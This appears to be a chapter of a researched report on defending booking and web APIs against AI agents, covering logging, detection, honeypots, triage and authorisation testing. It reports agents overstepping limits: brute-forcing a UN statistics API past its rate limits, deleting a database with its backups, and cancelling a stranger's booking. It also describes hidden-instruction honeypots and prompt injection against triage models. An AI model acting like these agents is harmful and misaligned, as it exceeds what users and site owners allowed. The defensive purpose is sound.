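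### Whether to block agents or serve them

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon from inside the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

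EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon complained of broken terms of service, a worse shopping experience and privacy risks. Amazon also argued that it has to filter out automated views before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Both companies may well be right, since a shop can have real security worries and still profit from keeping out a rival's assistant.

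A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the appeals court reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. The judges also thought a ban would restrict the development of emerging technology, according to Retail Insight Network. The decision concerned a preliminary order, and the case continues. The decision does not prevent sites from using technical blocks.

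Blocking agents affects the people who use them. When Chen and colleagues had AI models answer questions using pages that blocked them, the answers nearly always differed in substance from those based on the real page. Users see only the answer and may not learn that the site blocked the assistant.

Blocking automated callers can harm people with disabilities more than other users. A blind person may rely on an AI assistant to use a booking page whose buttons lack screen-reader labels. Detectors may also mistake people for agents. Someone who dictates text or navigates by keyboard can produce no pointer movement and fill a field all at once, much like the agents in the study by Wang and colleagues. The study's detector was nearly perfectly accurate, but its human sample was 56 undergraduates, which the researchers acknowledge is narrow, so the result doesn't show how often such users would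 be locked out. Visual CAPTCHAs shut out blind visitors, and off-the-shelf speech recognition has solved the audio versions that some sites offer instead.

Instead of blocking agents, a site can offer them a supported API that does less than the website. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each agent declare its identity, the user it represents and its intent, and carry a delegation token linked to the user's account. The site could then give agents their own rate limits and graduated access. For the gym, an agent might be allowed to see the timetable and book or cancel its member's own classes, with a small daily quota for each.

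A prototype described in *terms.txt* (2026) does part of this in about 550 lines of code. It publishes a site's terms, verifies signatures, reads a signed statement of intent and issues receipts. Web Bot Auth still has no standard way to express which user has delegated which permissions, so a supplier would have to combine it with the OAuth tokens that the supplier issues to its members.

Attackers won't limit themselves to the supported API, and neither will a member's agent if the API lacks something the member wants. The website's endpoints therefore still need the same permission checks and quotas. But the API gives honest agents a reason to identify themselves, and lets the supplier cut off one that misbehaves without banning the rest. For most booking systems, providing an API seems a better use of effort than trying to detect every agent. Blocking makes more sense for callers that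 exceed their limits, whoever they are, and for operations that no member would sensibly delegate.

Agents still have an unfair advantage over members booking on their phones, because they can check for a free place every second. A gym could collect requests for the first ten minutes after booking opens and then draw lots, with one entry per member, so that being faster doesn't help.

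## Logging requests, detecting probes and responding

Permission checks and quotas work without supervision, but they don't alert the owner when somebody is testing them. An agent that has tried 400 reservation numbers and been refused each time has done no harm yet, but its next request may reach an operation that lacks a check. The owner can notice in time only if the server records what callers do and a person or program checks the records for abnormal activity (anomaly monitoring).

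### What to record

Most web servers keep an access log with the time, the network address, the web address requested and a status code. In a GraphQL API such as the gym's, where most operations share one web address, that log can't distinguish a booking from a cancellation. A useful entry, here for an invented refusal, holds more:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Caller | Member 20381, through an assistant |
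| Credential | Token number 7F3A |
| Action | Cancel reservation |
| Object | Reservation 4182, owned by member 11745 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Reason | Caller is not the owner |
| Origin | Network address and declared software |
| Time | 09:14:07.312 UTC, from the server's clock |
| Request chain | R-88120, a number that every service handling the request also logs |

The log should record why a request was refused, even when the caller isn't told. The repaired cancellation code replies "not found" both when a reservation doesn't exist and when it belongs to someone else. The log should distinguish these cases, because a mistyped number usually matches no reservation, while a caller trying other members' bookings produces many refusals of the second kind.

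Recording the object's owner also helps to find missing access checks. If Bird's account is right, the gym's server allowed the cancellation, so the gym could have found it by searching the log for successful cancellations by anyone other than the owner or staff, but not by searching for refusals. Apart from parents who cancel for their children, few such entries have an innocent explanation. The server's operator can run the same search every night on all operations that change a record.

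Engineers copy logs into other systems and keep them for months, so an entry should leave out anything a thief could use, including passwords, card numbers, health details and tokens. To match requests made with the same token, the endpoint's owner can log the token's ID number or a fingerprint computed from the token with a secret key, neither of which works as a credential. Web addresses need the same care because some contain secrets, such as an access key.

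An intruder who takes over the booking server may try to delete the evidence from its logs. The server should therefore send each log entry to a separate machine, where it can add entries but not change or delete them.

### Patterns that suggest probing

A long run of refusals is the easiest pattern to spot, but a buggy app can cause one by repeating the same failing request for hours. Refusals spread over many objects or operations are better evidence of probing. A member's attempts to cancel 30 strangers' reservations in an hour would be hard to explain as a mistake.

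Refused requests don't reveal an attack where an access check is missing, because every request succeeds. The sign in that case is enumeration, where one caller accesses far more objects than others in the same role. A receptionist may open 200 members' records in a shift, but a member should open only one. Counting distinct objects over a day or a week works better than counting requests per minute, because an agent can slow down but still has to access all 60,000 records to copy them.

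Apps also call endpoints in a few familiar orders, whereas an agent working from documentation or page code may call a series of operations that no current app uses. An owner can find unused operations by listing when a real client last called each one. If nothing depends on an operation, removing it is better than monitoring it.

A credential used from a new origin may be stolen. This signal works better for credentials used by programs than for those on members' phones. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has ready-made rules for cloud systems that flag a long-lived key on its first use from a new address, one token in use from several addresses, and rapid reading of many stored secrets.

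A client that spreads slow requests across several addresses can stay under every threshold that applies to a single address. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, found 14 home internet addresses in its logs, all from one provider in an African city. Two were active at a time, then both stopped and another two took over, until all 14 had been used. They made just over 6,000 requests in 13 hours, or seven or eight a minute, with randomised delays. GDELT suspects that an AI agent was steering an ordinary browser but has not confirmed it. No sensible rate limit would have caught that pace, and the crawl stood out only when someone looked at the addresses as a group.

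Agents also have habits that careful human intruders don't. Elastic's examples, drawn from what Hugging Face's staff saw in July, include repeating an action that had already succeeded and following a skilled move with a malformed command. Elastic advises using these habits as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. This seems right, since a member's harmless assistant probably repeats itself too.

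Normal traffic changes over time. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs the United Nations data exchange HDX, describes unprecedented spikes in web traffic over the past year, driven largely by automation. It reports that overall internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025, while AI-bot and crawler traffic almost quadrupled. A monitor whose baseline predates such a rise will flag ordinary assistants, and one that keeps updating its baseline may come to classify a slow intruder's activity as normal.

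### The UN data hub

UNCTADstat is the statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) reports that someone used the scanning service urlquery.net to open addresses on the site's API more than 16,500 times between 13 April and 19 June 2026, or about 240 times a day. Rowan H-J, an engineer, worked from urlquery's public records and the access logs of small wikis, and did not have UNCTAD's own logs.

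The records show callers guessing one field name after another to find out what data the API held. They were looking for public statistics, such as an index of countries' productive capacity. They also got around one of the API's restrictions. Riley (2026) reports in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* that the API refused only 82 requests for exceeding its rate limit, and the requests kept coming.

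Rowan H-J thinks the callers were very likely OpenAI's agents. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one scan, a new page on a public wiki listed the exact addresses the scans had used. The wiki's logs tie that page and related activity to 54 Microsoft cloud addresses, 45 of which were also used to edit another wiki where OpenAI has confirmed its agents were active. Some pages the callers built had labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1". The attribution became stronger when UNCTAD disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of the activity (Arete News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.*, 2026).

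The public learned of this when Transluce's group released the urlquery records on 23 September. Rowan H-J published the analysis on 26 September, 166 days after the first scan and 99 days after the last. It isn't clear whether UNCTAD's staff had noticed anything before then. Missing the activity would have done little harm, since the agency says the callers did not compromise confidential information or disrupt the service.

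The origin and credential fields, two of the usual signals, would have been nearly useless to UNCTAD because they didn't identify who was behind the requests. The requests came from the browser of a legitimate security service and carried a key that the site's own data viewer sends for every visitor. The action and reason fields would have been more helpful, because ordinary visitors don't guess at field names.

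The dates also show how long an owner needs to keep logs. If UNCTAD deleted its entries after 90 days, its oldest entry on the day Rowan H-J published would have been from 28 June, nine days after the last scan. Operators' own logs, if they still exist, might also show whether agents reached sensitive data on Australian and other sites, which Majid and colleagues could not determine from public records. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping entries about refusals and about access to private records, since such entries are short and take little storage.

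### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large booking service handles a million sessions a day, ten of them malicious. A broad detector that catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. A narrower detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags one harmless session in a million would raise about six true alarms and one false one.

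The share of alarms that are real is

*πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

where *π* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false alarms among honest sessions. For the broad detector this comes to 1%, and for the narrow signal to 86%. When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising the broad detector's catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days, while cutting its false alarms to 0.01% would save 900 wasted investigations a day.

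If an analyst needs 30 minutes for each alert, the broad detector creates 505 hours of work a day, enough for 63 people. Each day, the narrow signal creates 3.5 hours of work but misses four intrusions.

The same broad detector is much more useful during an attack. If 10,000 of the million sessions are malicious, it raises 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm is 91% likely to be real. Owners can therefore prepare stricter settings and turn them on when other evidence suggests that a campaign has begun.

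Requiring two detectors to fire before raising an alarm reduces false alarms less than it would if their errors were independent, because their errors often coincide. With independent errors, requiring two broad detectors to fire would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million and still catch 98% of intrusions. But a receptionist's first day at a new branch involves a new network, many unfamiliar records and many mistyped numbers, so innocent activity can trigger several detectors at once.

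Owners also have reason to doubt any claimed false-alarm rate of one in a million. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester has to see about three million honest sessions without a false alarm. The large service could do that in three days, but a supplier with 5,000 sessions a day would need more than a year and a half. Small suppliers are better off with signals designed to produce few false alarms.

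### Decoys, planted credentials and honeypots

A decoy is something that no honest caller has a reason to touch. An owner might add an operation called "export all members" to the API, connect it to nothing, and raise an alert whenever somebody calls it. The owner can also plant a credential, such as a key in a configuration file where an intruder would look, and raise an alert when somebody uses it. The key has no permissions, so the intruder gains nothing from using it.

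Decoys raise few false alarms because no real task uses them, but they miss many intruders. Bird's agent needed only the real cancel operation, so no decoy would have saved the stranger's place. Agents also make decoys harder to choose, because an assistant may read all of an API's documentation and try whatever looks useful. Many honest assistants would call an operation named "search classes". Very few should call one that exports every member's details, and an assistant that does has probably gone beyond what its user asked for. Planted keys could also expose errand agents like those that searched the web for FBI keys.

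*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot, which is a whole fake system, built to recognise AI agents. The researchers took a standard fake remote-login server and hid instructions in its output that a language model would be likely to follow. A conventional attack script ignores such instructions. A person might follow them but takes longer to respond, so response time helps to distinguish people from agents. In about three months the honeypot received 8,130,731 attempts, of which the researchers attributed eight to potential AI agents. The count is now of historical interest, given the campaigns of 2026, and it covers only agents that followed the hidden instructions.

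Newer honeypots try to waste an agent's time as well as recognise it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, reviews several. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has done so far. AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes luring autonomous attackers into an isolated shadow system. If a server mistakenly deceives a member's legitimate assistant in this way, it may do more damage than blocking it would, because the member would believe the booking had gone through.

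BlackSea, another system in the *Say Shibboleth* review, places booby-trapped files on the honeypot that run code on the attacker's machine. Most owners should not use this technique, because running code on someone else's computer is illegal in many countries and the computer may belong to another victim. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face launched part of their attack from a third party's system they had taken over.

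Attackers can also prompt their agents to recognise honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii, an agent for security testing, identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19% without them. Models are also becoming better at resisting hidden instructions, which weakens the trick that Reworr and Volkov relied on. These results favour simple decoys inside the real application over a separate fake server, because anyone can download the fake server and learn to recognise its design, while an extra operation in a real API looks like the others and can be named to fit.

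### Alert triage by language models

Triage means deciding which alerts need action. A language model can do some of it by collecting the log entries around an alert, linking related alerts and writing a short summary for the analyst. Elastic says its security team cut triage from 30 minutes per alert to under three this way. Even at three minutes each, the broad detector's 1,010 daily alerts would take about 50 hours, so the model also has to dismiss most of them without human review.

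Suppose it dismisses 98% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones (both figures are invented). Analysts would then see about nine true alerts and 20 false ones a day, which three or four people could investigate thoroughly. That is better than the six true alerts from the narrow signal, but it costs more.

It is hard to say whether real products reach such rates. Elastic demonstrated its tool, Attack Discovery, by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion from public reports and mock data. The tool linked the stages of the attack, but Elastic gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Australian guidance from May 2026, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, describes a hypothetical organisation that gradually builds confidence in an AI platform's ability to suppress false positives. Elsewhere, it warns about made-up outputs and overreliance, and tells organisations to check outputs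 against evidence. The hypothetical organisation could grow more confident in the platform even as it misses attacks, because a wrongly dismissed alert looks exactly like a rightly dismissed one.

Checking a sample of dismissed alerts finds such mistakes very slowly. With the invented figures, the model dismisses about 980 alerts a day, and one of them is real every two days on average. An analyst who rechecked 50 dismissed alerts a day would find a missed attack about once every 40 days. Replaying known attacks into the alert stream, without telling the analysts which they are, gives a usable estimate of the error rate within days.

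The attacker also writes some of the text the model reads. Booking notes, declared software names and web addresses end up in logs, and any of them can contain text meant to make the model classify the activity as routine. *Say Shibboleth* cites a demonstration in which a malicious web server used its responses to take control of an AI testing agent, and defenders' models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Owners can reduce the risk by withholding free text from the model where they can, and by preventing it from dismissing certain alerts, such as the use of a planted credential.

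AI-assisted triage first flagged the intrusion at Hugging Face, but a missed escalation then delayed the response. When staff later tried to analyse it with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the attack code in the evidence, according to Elastic. The staff used their own analysis agents instead. Other owners would be wise to test in advance whether their chosen model will accept attack code.

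### The time condition

Monitoring prevents harm only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time to harm*

The three steps on the left happen in sequence, and both sides count time from the start of the intrusion. Under this condition, even a good detector can be worthless if the later steps are slow. Suppose the monitoring system searches the logs every five minutes, an analyst takes 30 minutes to judge the alert, and an engineer needs ten minutes to revoke the credential. The total is up to 45 minutes if the analyst starts at once, but with 200 alerts already waiting, the analyst may not start until the following week.

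Containment takes longer still if the intruder holds a signed token, which may keep working until it expires. An owner who can't wait that long can keep a list of withdrawn tokens on every server.

The most widely quoted figure for how quickly attackers steal data comes from Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*. According to the announcement in KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025 reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. Most intrusions took longer, though Palo Alto Networks says some took less than an hour. The data come from more than 750 major cases between October 2024 and September 2025, all from organisations that called in a response team.

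The company attributes the speed-up to AI, but the figure covers all intrusions, including manual ones, and predates nearly all the agent campaigns of 2026. It probably overstates how much time defenders would have to respond to an attack by an agent.

| Event | Time available | Response that could finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's agent cancels a stranger's place | One request | A permission check |
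| PocketOS's agent deletes a database and its backups | 9 seconds | An automatic block or a delayed deletion |
| Unit 42's fastest quarter of intrusions | 72 minutes | An analyst already on duty with a short queue |
| A typical break-in in the October campaign | About 23 hours before entry | Staff on the next working day |

The last row shows where human monitoring still has a good chance of working. Each failed attempt during those 23 hours could have left a log entry. An owner who responds to probing has hours to act, but may have only seconds if they wait for evidence of theft.

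The condition is also less strict than it looks for theft of many records, because a block partway through still protects the rest, whereas a single deletion is either stopped in time or not. If an automatic block stops an agent 20 seconds into copying a table of 60,000 rows at 1,000 rows a second, the agent has 20,000 rows and the other 40,000 are safe.

### Blocking automatically

When an attack can do harm in seconds, the response has to be automated. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* supports running response plans at machine speed but calls for human approval of actions that have a high impact or change a system's state. Read literally, this advice would rule out automatically revoking a credential, which is the response a nine-second attack requires. A sensible compromise is to let programs take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a credential, and leave permanent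 ones to people.

An automatic block is worth making if

*p × H > (1 − p) × F*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm the block would still prevent and *F* is the cost of blocking an honest caller. For the broad detector, *H* has to be about 100 times *F*. For the narrow signal, a block pays off even if *H* is only a fifth of *F*. The owner can therefore use the broad detector for mild steps with a very low *F*, such as requiring the member to confirm on their phone or holding a cancelled place for longer. Use of a planted credential justifies pausing the session at once.

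*F* varies greatly between credentials. If the supplier pauses one member's session by mistake, the member is annoyed and has to log in again. If it pauses the credential of the service that takes bookings, every gym it serves stops taking them. That credential is also among the most useful to an intruder, so a rule that exempts it would protect only the least important accounts. The supplier can instead start a clean copy of the service with a new credential and then cut off the old one. Giving the compromised copy a new credential would hand that credential to the intruder. Staff have to rehearse the switch, because the first attempt rarely goes smoothly.

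Attackers can also trigger a block on purpose. If ten failed logins lock an account, anyone who knows a member's email address can lock that member out just before booking opens. If the server blocks network addresses, one person can get a whole office blocked. A member could trigger a decoy by clicking a link somebody sent them.

Owners can avoid much of this by choosing which behavior triggers a response and whom the response affects. Failed logins should slow further attempts from the same source without affecting the member's existing sessions. A decoy should raise an alarm only for requests that can't result from following a link. When a caller does something suspicious with a valid credential, pausing that credential is usually right even if its owner is innocent, because someone else may be using it.

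Some false blocks will still happen, and a faulty rule can block thousands of people in a minute. The owner should cap the number of accounts a program may block, say 20 in ten minutes. If the program only stopped blocking at the cap, an attacker with 500 accounts could keep using the rest. The system should instead suspend the affected operation for everyone and call an engineer. For a gym, this would mean nobody could cancel a class for a quarter of an hour.

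## Building authorisation into design, code and tests

Blocking a caller or suspending an operation limits the damage from a missing permission check, but by then some damage is permanent. In November 2025, a flaw in the API of OpenReview, a platform that runs peer review for many machine-learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the review scores to their pre-breach values but couldn't restore anyone's anonymity. Only a correct check at the time of release would have prevented this.

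### NIST's framework

A secure development lifecycle assigns security tasks to every stage of software development, from design to repair after release. NIST describes such tasks in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). In spring 2026, NIST still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as the final version. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, according to its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* project page.

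The draft, by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, has four groups of practices:

- Prepare the organisation, which includes writing down security requirements and deciding who is responsible for what.
- Protect the software from tampering and unauthorised access.
- Produce well-secured software, which covers design, coding and testing.
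- Respond to vulnerabilities that remain after release.

It adds two practices to version 1.1, one on improving the process over time and one on making updates reliable, for example by releasing them in stages and keeping a way to roll them back.

The SSDF sets out results to achieve and leaves the methods open. Booth and colleagues say that it is not intended as a checklist and that none of its examples is required. A supplier of any size can therefore use it, but could also follow it sincerely and never test whether one member can cancel another's booking. The steps below are one way to fill that gap, using an invented endpoint.

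### Abuse cases

Suppose the gym's software supplier wants to add "transfer reservation", which lets a member give a place in a class to a friend. A use case describes how this should work, and an abuse case describes how a caller might use it in a way the gym doesn't want. The design stage is the natural time to write them, because the SSDF recommends risk modelling then, with more rigorous assessment of high-risk areas such as access control.

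| What a caller might try | Rule that follows |
|---|---|
| Transfer a stranger's reservation to themselves | Only the owner or the gym's administrator may transfer it |
| Give a place to someone who hasn't agreed | The recipient has to accept first |
| Try member numbers to learn which ones exist | Give the same reply for unknown and unwilling recipients |
| Transfer a place after the class has started | Refuse from the start time on |
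| Pass a place to a friend while others are on the waitlist | Not yet decided |

Somebody at the gym has to decide the last row rather than the developer, because some gyms would consider it generous and others would call it queue-jumping. If nobody decides, the code will allow it because no line forbids it.

Designers writing abuse cases now have to consider agents as well as attackers. An agent asked to get its user a place in a full class might discover that transfers bypass the waitlist and use a transfer to get in, even though the user never thought of doing so.

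The draft SSDF also calls for a design review by a qualified person who did not work on the design, an automated process, or both, and for a record of design decisions and approved exceptions. The record is easy to neglect, but the gym will need it later to write tests that match its decisions.

### Refusing endpoints that declare no policy

A web framework is ready-made code that receives requests and passes each one to the developer's own code. Developers can set it up so that every endpoint has to declare who may use it:

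```
endpoint "transfer reservation":
    callers: member, administrator
    object: the reservation named in the request
    condition: caller owns it, or administers its gym
    runs: transfer()
```

When the program starts, it checks its list of endpoints and stops with an error if any of them does not declare who may call it. This applies denial by default before any caller is involved. An endpoint meant for everybody, such as the timetable, has to declare "anyone", so nobody can make an endpoint public by forgetting the declaration.

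A developer in a hurry can still write "any member" to make the error go away. The 30 published access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues collected from 25 open-source web applications show how much this matters. The advisories classify 10 as missing authorisation, 15 as failures to check the caller's right to the particular object, and 5 as other kinds. A start-up check that requires only a role would help mainly with the 10. To help with the 15, it must also require the object and the condition for every endpoint that names a record.

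### Code review

Another developer then reviews the change before it is merged into the main code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, to review a change that contained two security flaws. Participants asked to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find the flaws as those who were not. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change.

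The two flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. A reviewer can recognise both on sight without knowing the application's rules. A missing ownership check is harder to spot, especially because reviewers usually look at the lines that changed, and the missing line isn't among them. The experiment suggests that a reviewer asked a specific question will do better than one asked for general comments. For the new endpoint, the question might be where the code checks that the caller owns the reservation.

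### The authorisation matrix

An authorisation matrix lists every endpoint against every kind of caller and records whether the server should allow or refuse the request. Suppose the supplier's API has 40 endpoints, including the new one, and the developers consider four kinds of caller: somebody who hasn't logged in, a member who doesn't own the record, the member who does, and an administrator. That gives 40 × 4 = 160 expected answers.

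| Kind of endpoint | Number | Anonymous | Another member | Owner | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information, such as the timetable | 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A member's bookings and profile | 12 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| A member's card details and private messages | 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Running the gym, such as adding a class | 16 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

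The table lists 64 allowed requests and 96 refused ones. Developers' ordinary tests mostly cover the allowed requests, because people test whether a feature works for its intended user. If they test each endpoint once, with that user, they check 40 of the 160 entries and none of the refusals.

A program can run the whole matrix:

```
for each endpoint in the running program's own list:
    for each caller in the matrix:
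        expected = matrix[endpoint, caller]
        if expected is missing: fail the build

        reset the test data
        reply = send a valid request as this caller

        if expected is "allow":
            check that the action took place
        if expected is "refuse":
            check that the reply is a refusal
            check that no record changed
```

The list of endpoints has to come from the running program, because a written list will omit any endpoint the developers forgot to document. For a GraphQL API, the list has to contain operations instead of web addresses. When a developer adds a 41st endpoint, four answers are missing, and the build (the automatic process that prepares a new version) fails until somebody supplies them.

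The refusal test has to check the records as well as the reply, since a faulty server can cancel a booking and then return an error. It also has to use a request that would succeed if the booking's owner sent it. If the request contains a misspelled field, the server may reject it for that reason, and the test will pass without testing authorisation. Checking that the same request succeeds when the owner sends it rules this out.

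The 160 tests take 40 seconds at a quarter of a second per request, so they can run on every change to the code. If Bird's account of the gym is right, a test checking that one member cannot cancel another's reservation would have failed the first time anybody ran it.

### What the matrix misses

Each test sends one request at one moment, but the gym's rules can depend on timing. An owner may transfer a reservation before the class but not during it. With eight kinds of caller (adding a receptionist, a parent, a lapsed member and an assistant with a limited token) and four states of a class, the matrix grows to 40 × 8 × 4 = 1,280 answers. A computer can check those in just over five minutes, but a person has to decide what they should be, which is harder. Developers can generate the expected answers from the policy that the code uses, but then a mistake in the policy also appears in the expected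 answers, and the test passes.

Sequences of requests are even harder to test. A member might transfer a reservation to a friend and then cancel it, using permission that the server stored before the transfer. Another might book a place, give it away and book again to get around a limit of one place per member. Each request in these sequences can be correct on its own. Developers can test the sequences in their abuse cases, but there are far too many possible sequences to test them all, and an agent can keep searching through the rest.

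The matrix also misses new fields. Suppose a developer adds "medical notes" to the reservation record, and an endpoint that lists a class's participants returns the whole record. The matrix still passes because members may call that endpoint, but they can now read every participant's notes. A stricter test compares the fields in each reply with an approved list and fails if any field is not on the list. A similar test sends extra fields, such as a different owner, and checks that the server ignores them.

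### Release with an entry and an owner

The release process can require an inventory entry for the new endpoint before it reaches the public. For "transfer reservation", the entry would list its purpose, permitted callers, kinds of data involved, the apps that use it, the team that owns it, and a date for reviewing whether anyone still needs it. Booth and colleagues suggest naming a code owner for each project and avoiding undocumented commands, and an inventory applies both ideas to individual endpoints. The build can compare the inventory with the program's own list of endpoints, as it does for the matrix, and block the release of any endpoint without an entry.

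An endpoint's owner has to be a team that can change its code. Someone has to receive the alert when an agent starts probing the endpoint at night, and a developer who has left the organisation can't respond.

The supplier can then turn the endpoint on for one gym before its other customers, with a way to turn it off again. This limits the harm from a mistake that every earlier step missed, but it won't reveal the mistake unless somebody at that gym, or an agent, happens to try something that should be forbidden.

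### How well the testing methods find missing checks

Static analysis examines source code without running it. It is good at finding flaws such as SQL injection, which are wrong in any application, so the same rule works for every application. To test it on access control, Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the 30 flaws they had collected. They also tested several arrangements of an AI agent on these flaws, all using the same model, MiniMax-2.5. An AI verifier then judged samples of the agents' reports.

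| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Reports per application | Reports the verifier confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | – | – |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | – |
| Agent free to explore | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Agent sent to each endpoint in turn | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| The same, stating each rule and trying to break it (ABSENTIA) | 19 | 77 | 51% |

The free agent was allowed 200 steps but used 59 on average, and it stopped in 24 of the 30 runs because it judged the task complete. Sending the same model to every endpoint raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. Switching to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, helped less. Of the 27 flaws whose endpoints the system had located, Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 and MiniMax-2.5 found 19.

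After the gym case, ASD advised Australian developers to scan their software for vulnerabilities. Conventional scanning is worth doing for other flaws, but neither analyser found any of these. ASD also recommended using AI in quality assurance, which looks more promising if somebody makes the AI check the endpoints one by one.

An ABSENTIA audit costs a median of $44 in model fees, roughly what the hacker in the October campaign spent on each successful break-in. The developers' time costs more. If a developer needs 15 minutes for each of the 77 reports, reading them takes 19 hours, and about half the reports will be wrong. A human security reviewer, who was stricter than the AI verifier, confirmed only 42% of a sample. The audit suits major releases better than every small change, because the system can reuse only 37% of its earlier verdicts after a typical change.

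Dynamic testing sends requests to a running copy of the program. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes a scanner that reads an API's specification, sends requests under several identities and compares the replies. If a stranger gets the same data as the owner, the scanner reports a leak, and it can fail a build if the leak is serious enough. It doesn't yet support roles, so it can't test whether a member can use an administrator's function. Its developers also leave requests that change data, such as the gym cancellation, to future work. Any dynamic test needs a working copy of the program, an account for every role and a way to put records into the right state. The matrix needs these too, but it compares each reply with an answer people have agreed on, so it can distinguish a leak from information that members are meant to share.

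Formal policy analysis turns the rules into logic and uses a solver to check a claim such as "no member can transfer a reservation they don't own". The solver covers every possible combination of caller, object and state, whereas the matrix covers 160. It either proves the claim or produces a counterexample. It is good at finding odd cases in attribute rules, such as two missing values that count as a match. But the proof covers only the policy, so any member can still take a stranger's place if the code for "transfer reservation" never checks the policy. Booth and colleagues suggest formal methods particularly for high-risk code, and a supplier with many gyms, roles and exceptions would get more from them than one with two kinds of user.

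There is no comparable figure for human review of access control. Unlike any of these tools, though, people can call the gym and ask what the rule is.

### Why a tool can't find a rule nobody stated

Suppose two gyms run the same code, which lets a member transfer a place while others are waiting, but only one gym wants to allow this. A tool that reads only the code must give the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them. A better model doesn't change this, because the difference isn't in the code. Duarte and colleagues give a similar example of an endpoint that returns an invoice to any logged-in user. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if invoices are shared documents.

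Tools therefore have to get the rule from somewhere else. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) reviews several that analyse source code. SPACE and CanCheck require developers to supply information about the rules. BolaRay and MOCGuard infer who owns a record from the relationships between database tables, using a few authorisation models that people defined in advance. MOCGuard can't handle an unfamiliar system whose rules change as it runs. ABSENTIA uses a language model to infer the rule from the surrounding code. This works when the code contains evidence, for example when 11 of 12 booking operations check the owner. It can't work for the gym's two-week booking limit if that limit appeared only in the web page's calendar.

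Inferring authorisation rules from live traffic is also possible, but it produces false alarms. The method in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) caught all the violations in its tests but also flagged 34% of the legitimate requests. At that rate, a service with a million legitimate requests a day would get more than 330,000 false alarms. The easiest fix is to write the rules down so that even a simple test can enforce them.

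### Code written by AI

The steps so far assume a team that designs, reviews and tests. But many applications now come from vibe coding, in which somebody describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes all of it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), the largest of these studies, identified 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or the app-building platform Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. The researchers ran four AI audits on each of 200 applications that were live on the internet, producing 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and false findings, two of the researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws by hand.

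Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw and 64% had broken access control, the most common category. More than three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in server-side code. The study has no matching group of applications written by people, so it doesn't show that AI does worse. OWASP's average of 3.74% for broken access control can't serve as the comparison, because OWASP's contributors tested different software by different methods. An equally thorough search would probably find many flaws in human-written hobby projects too.

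Deng and colleagues attributed 55% of the flaws to requests that left out a necessary security rule. Another 9% came from protection that the agent added in one place but not in others. In one application, it put a key check on a new group of endpoints and left 11 older ones open. In another, it left a note to add password verification later, and the application went live letting people log in without it.

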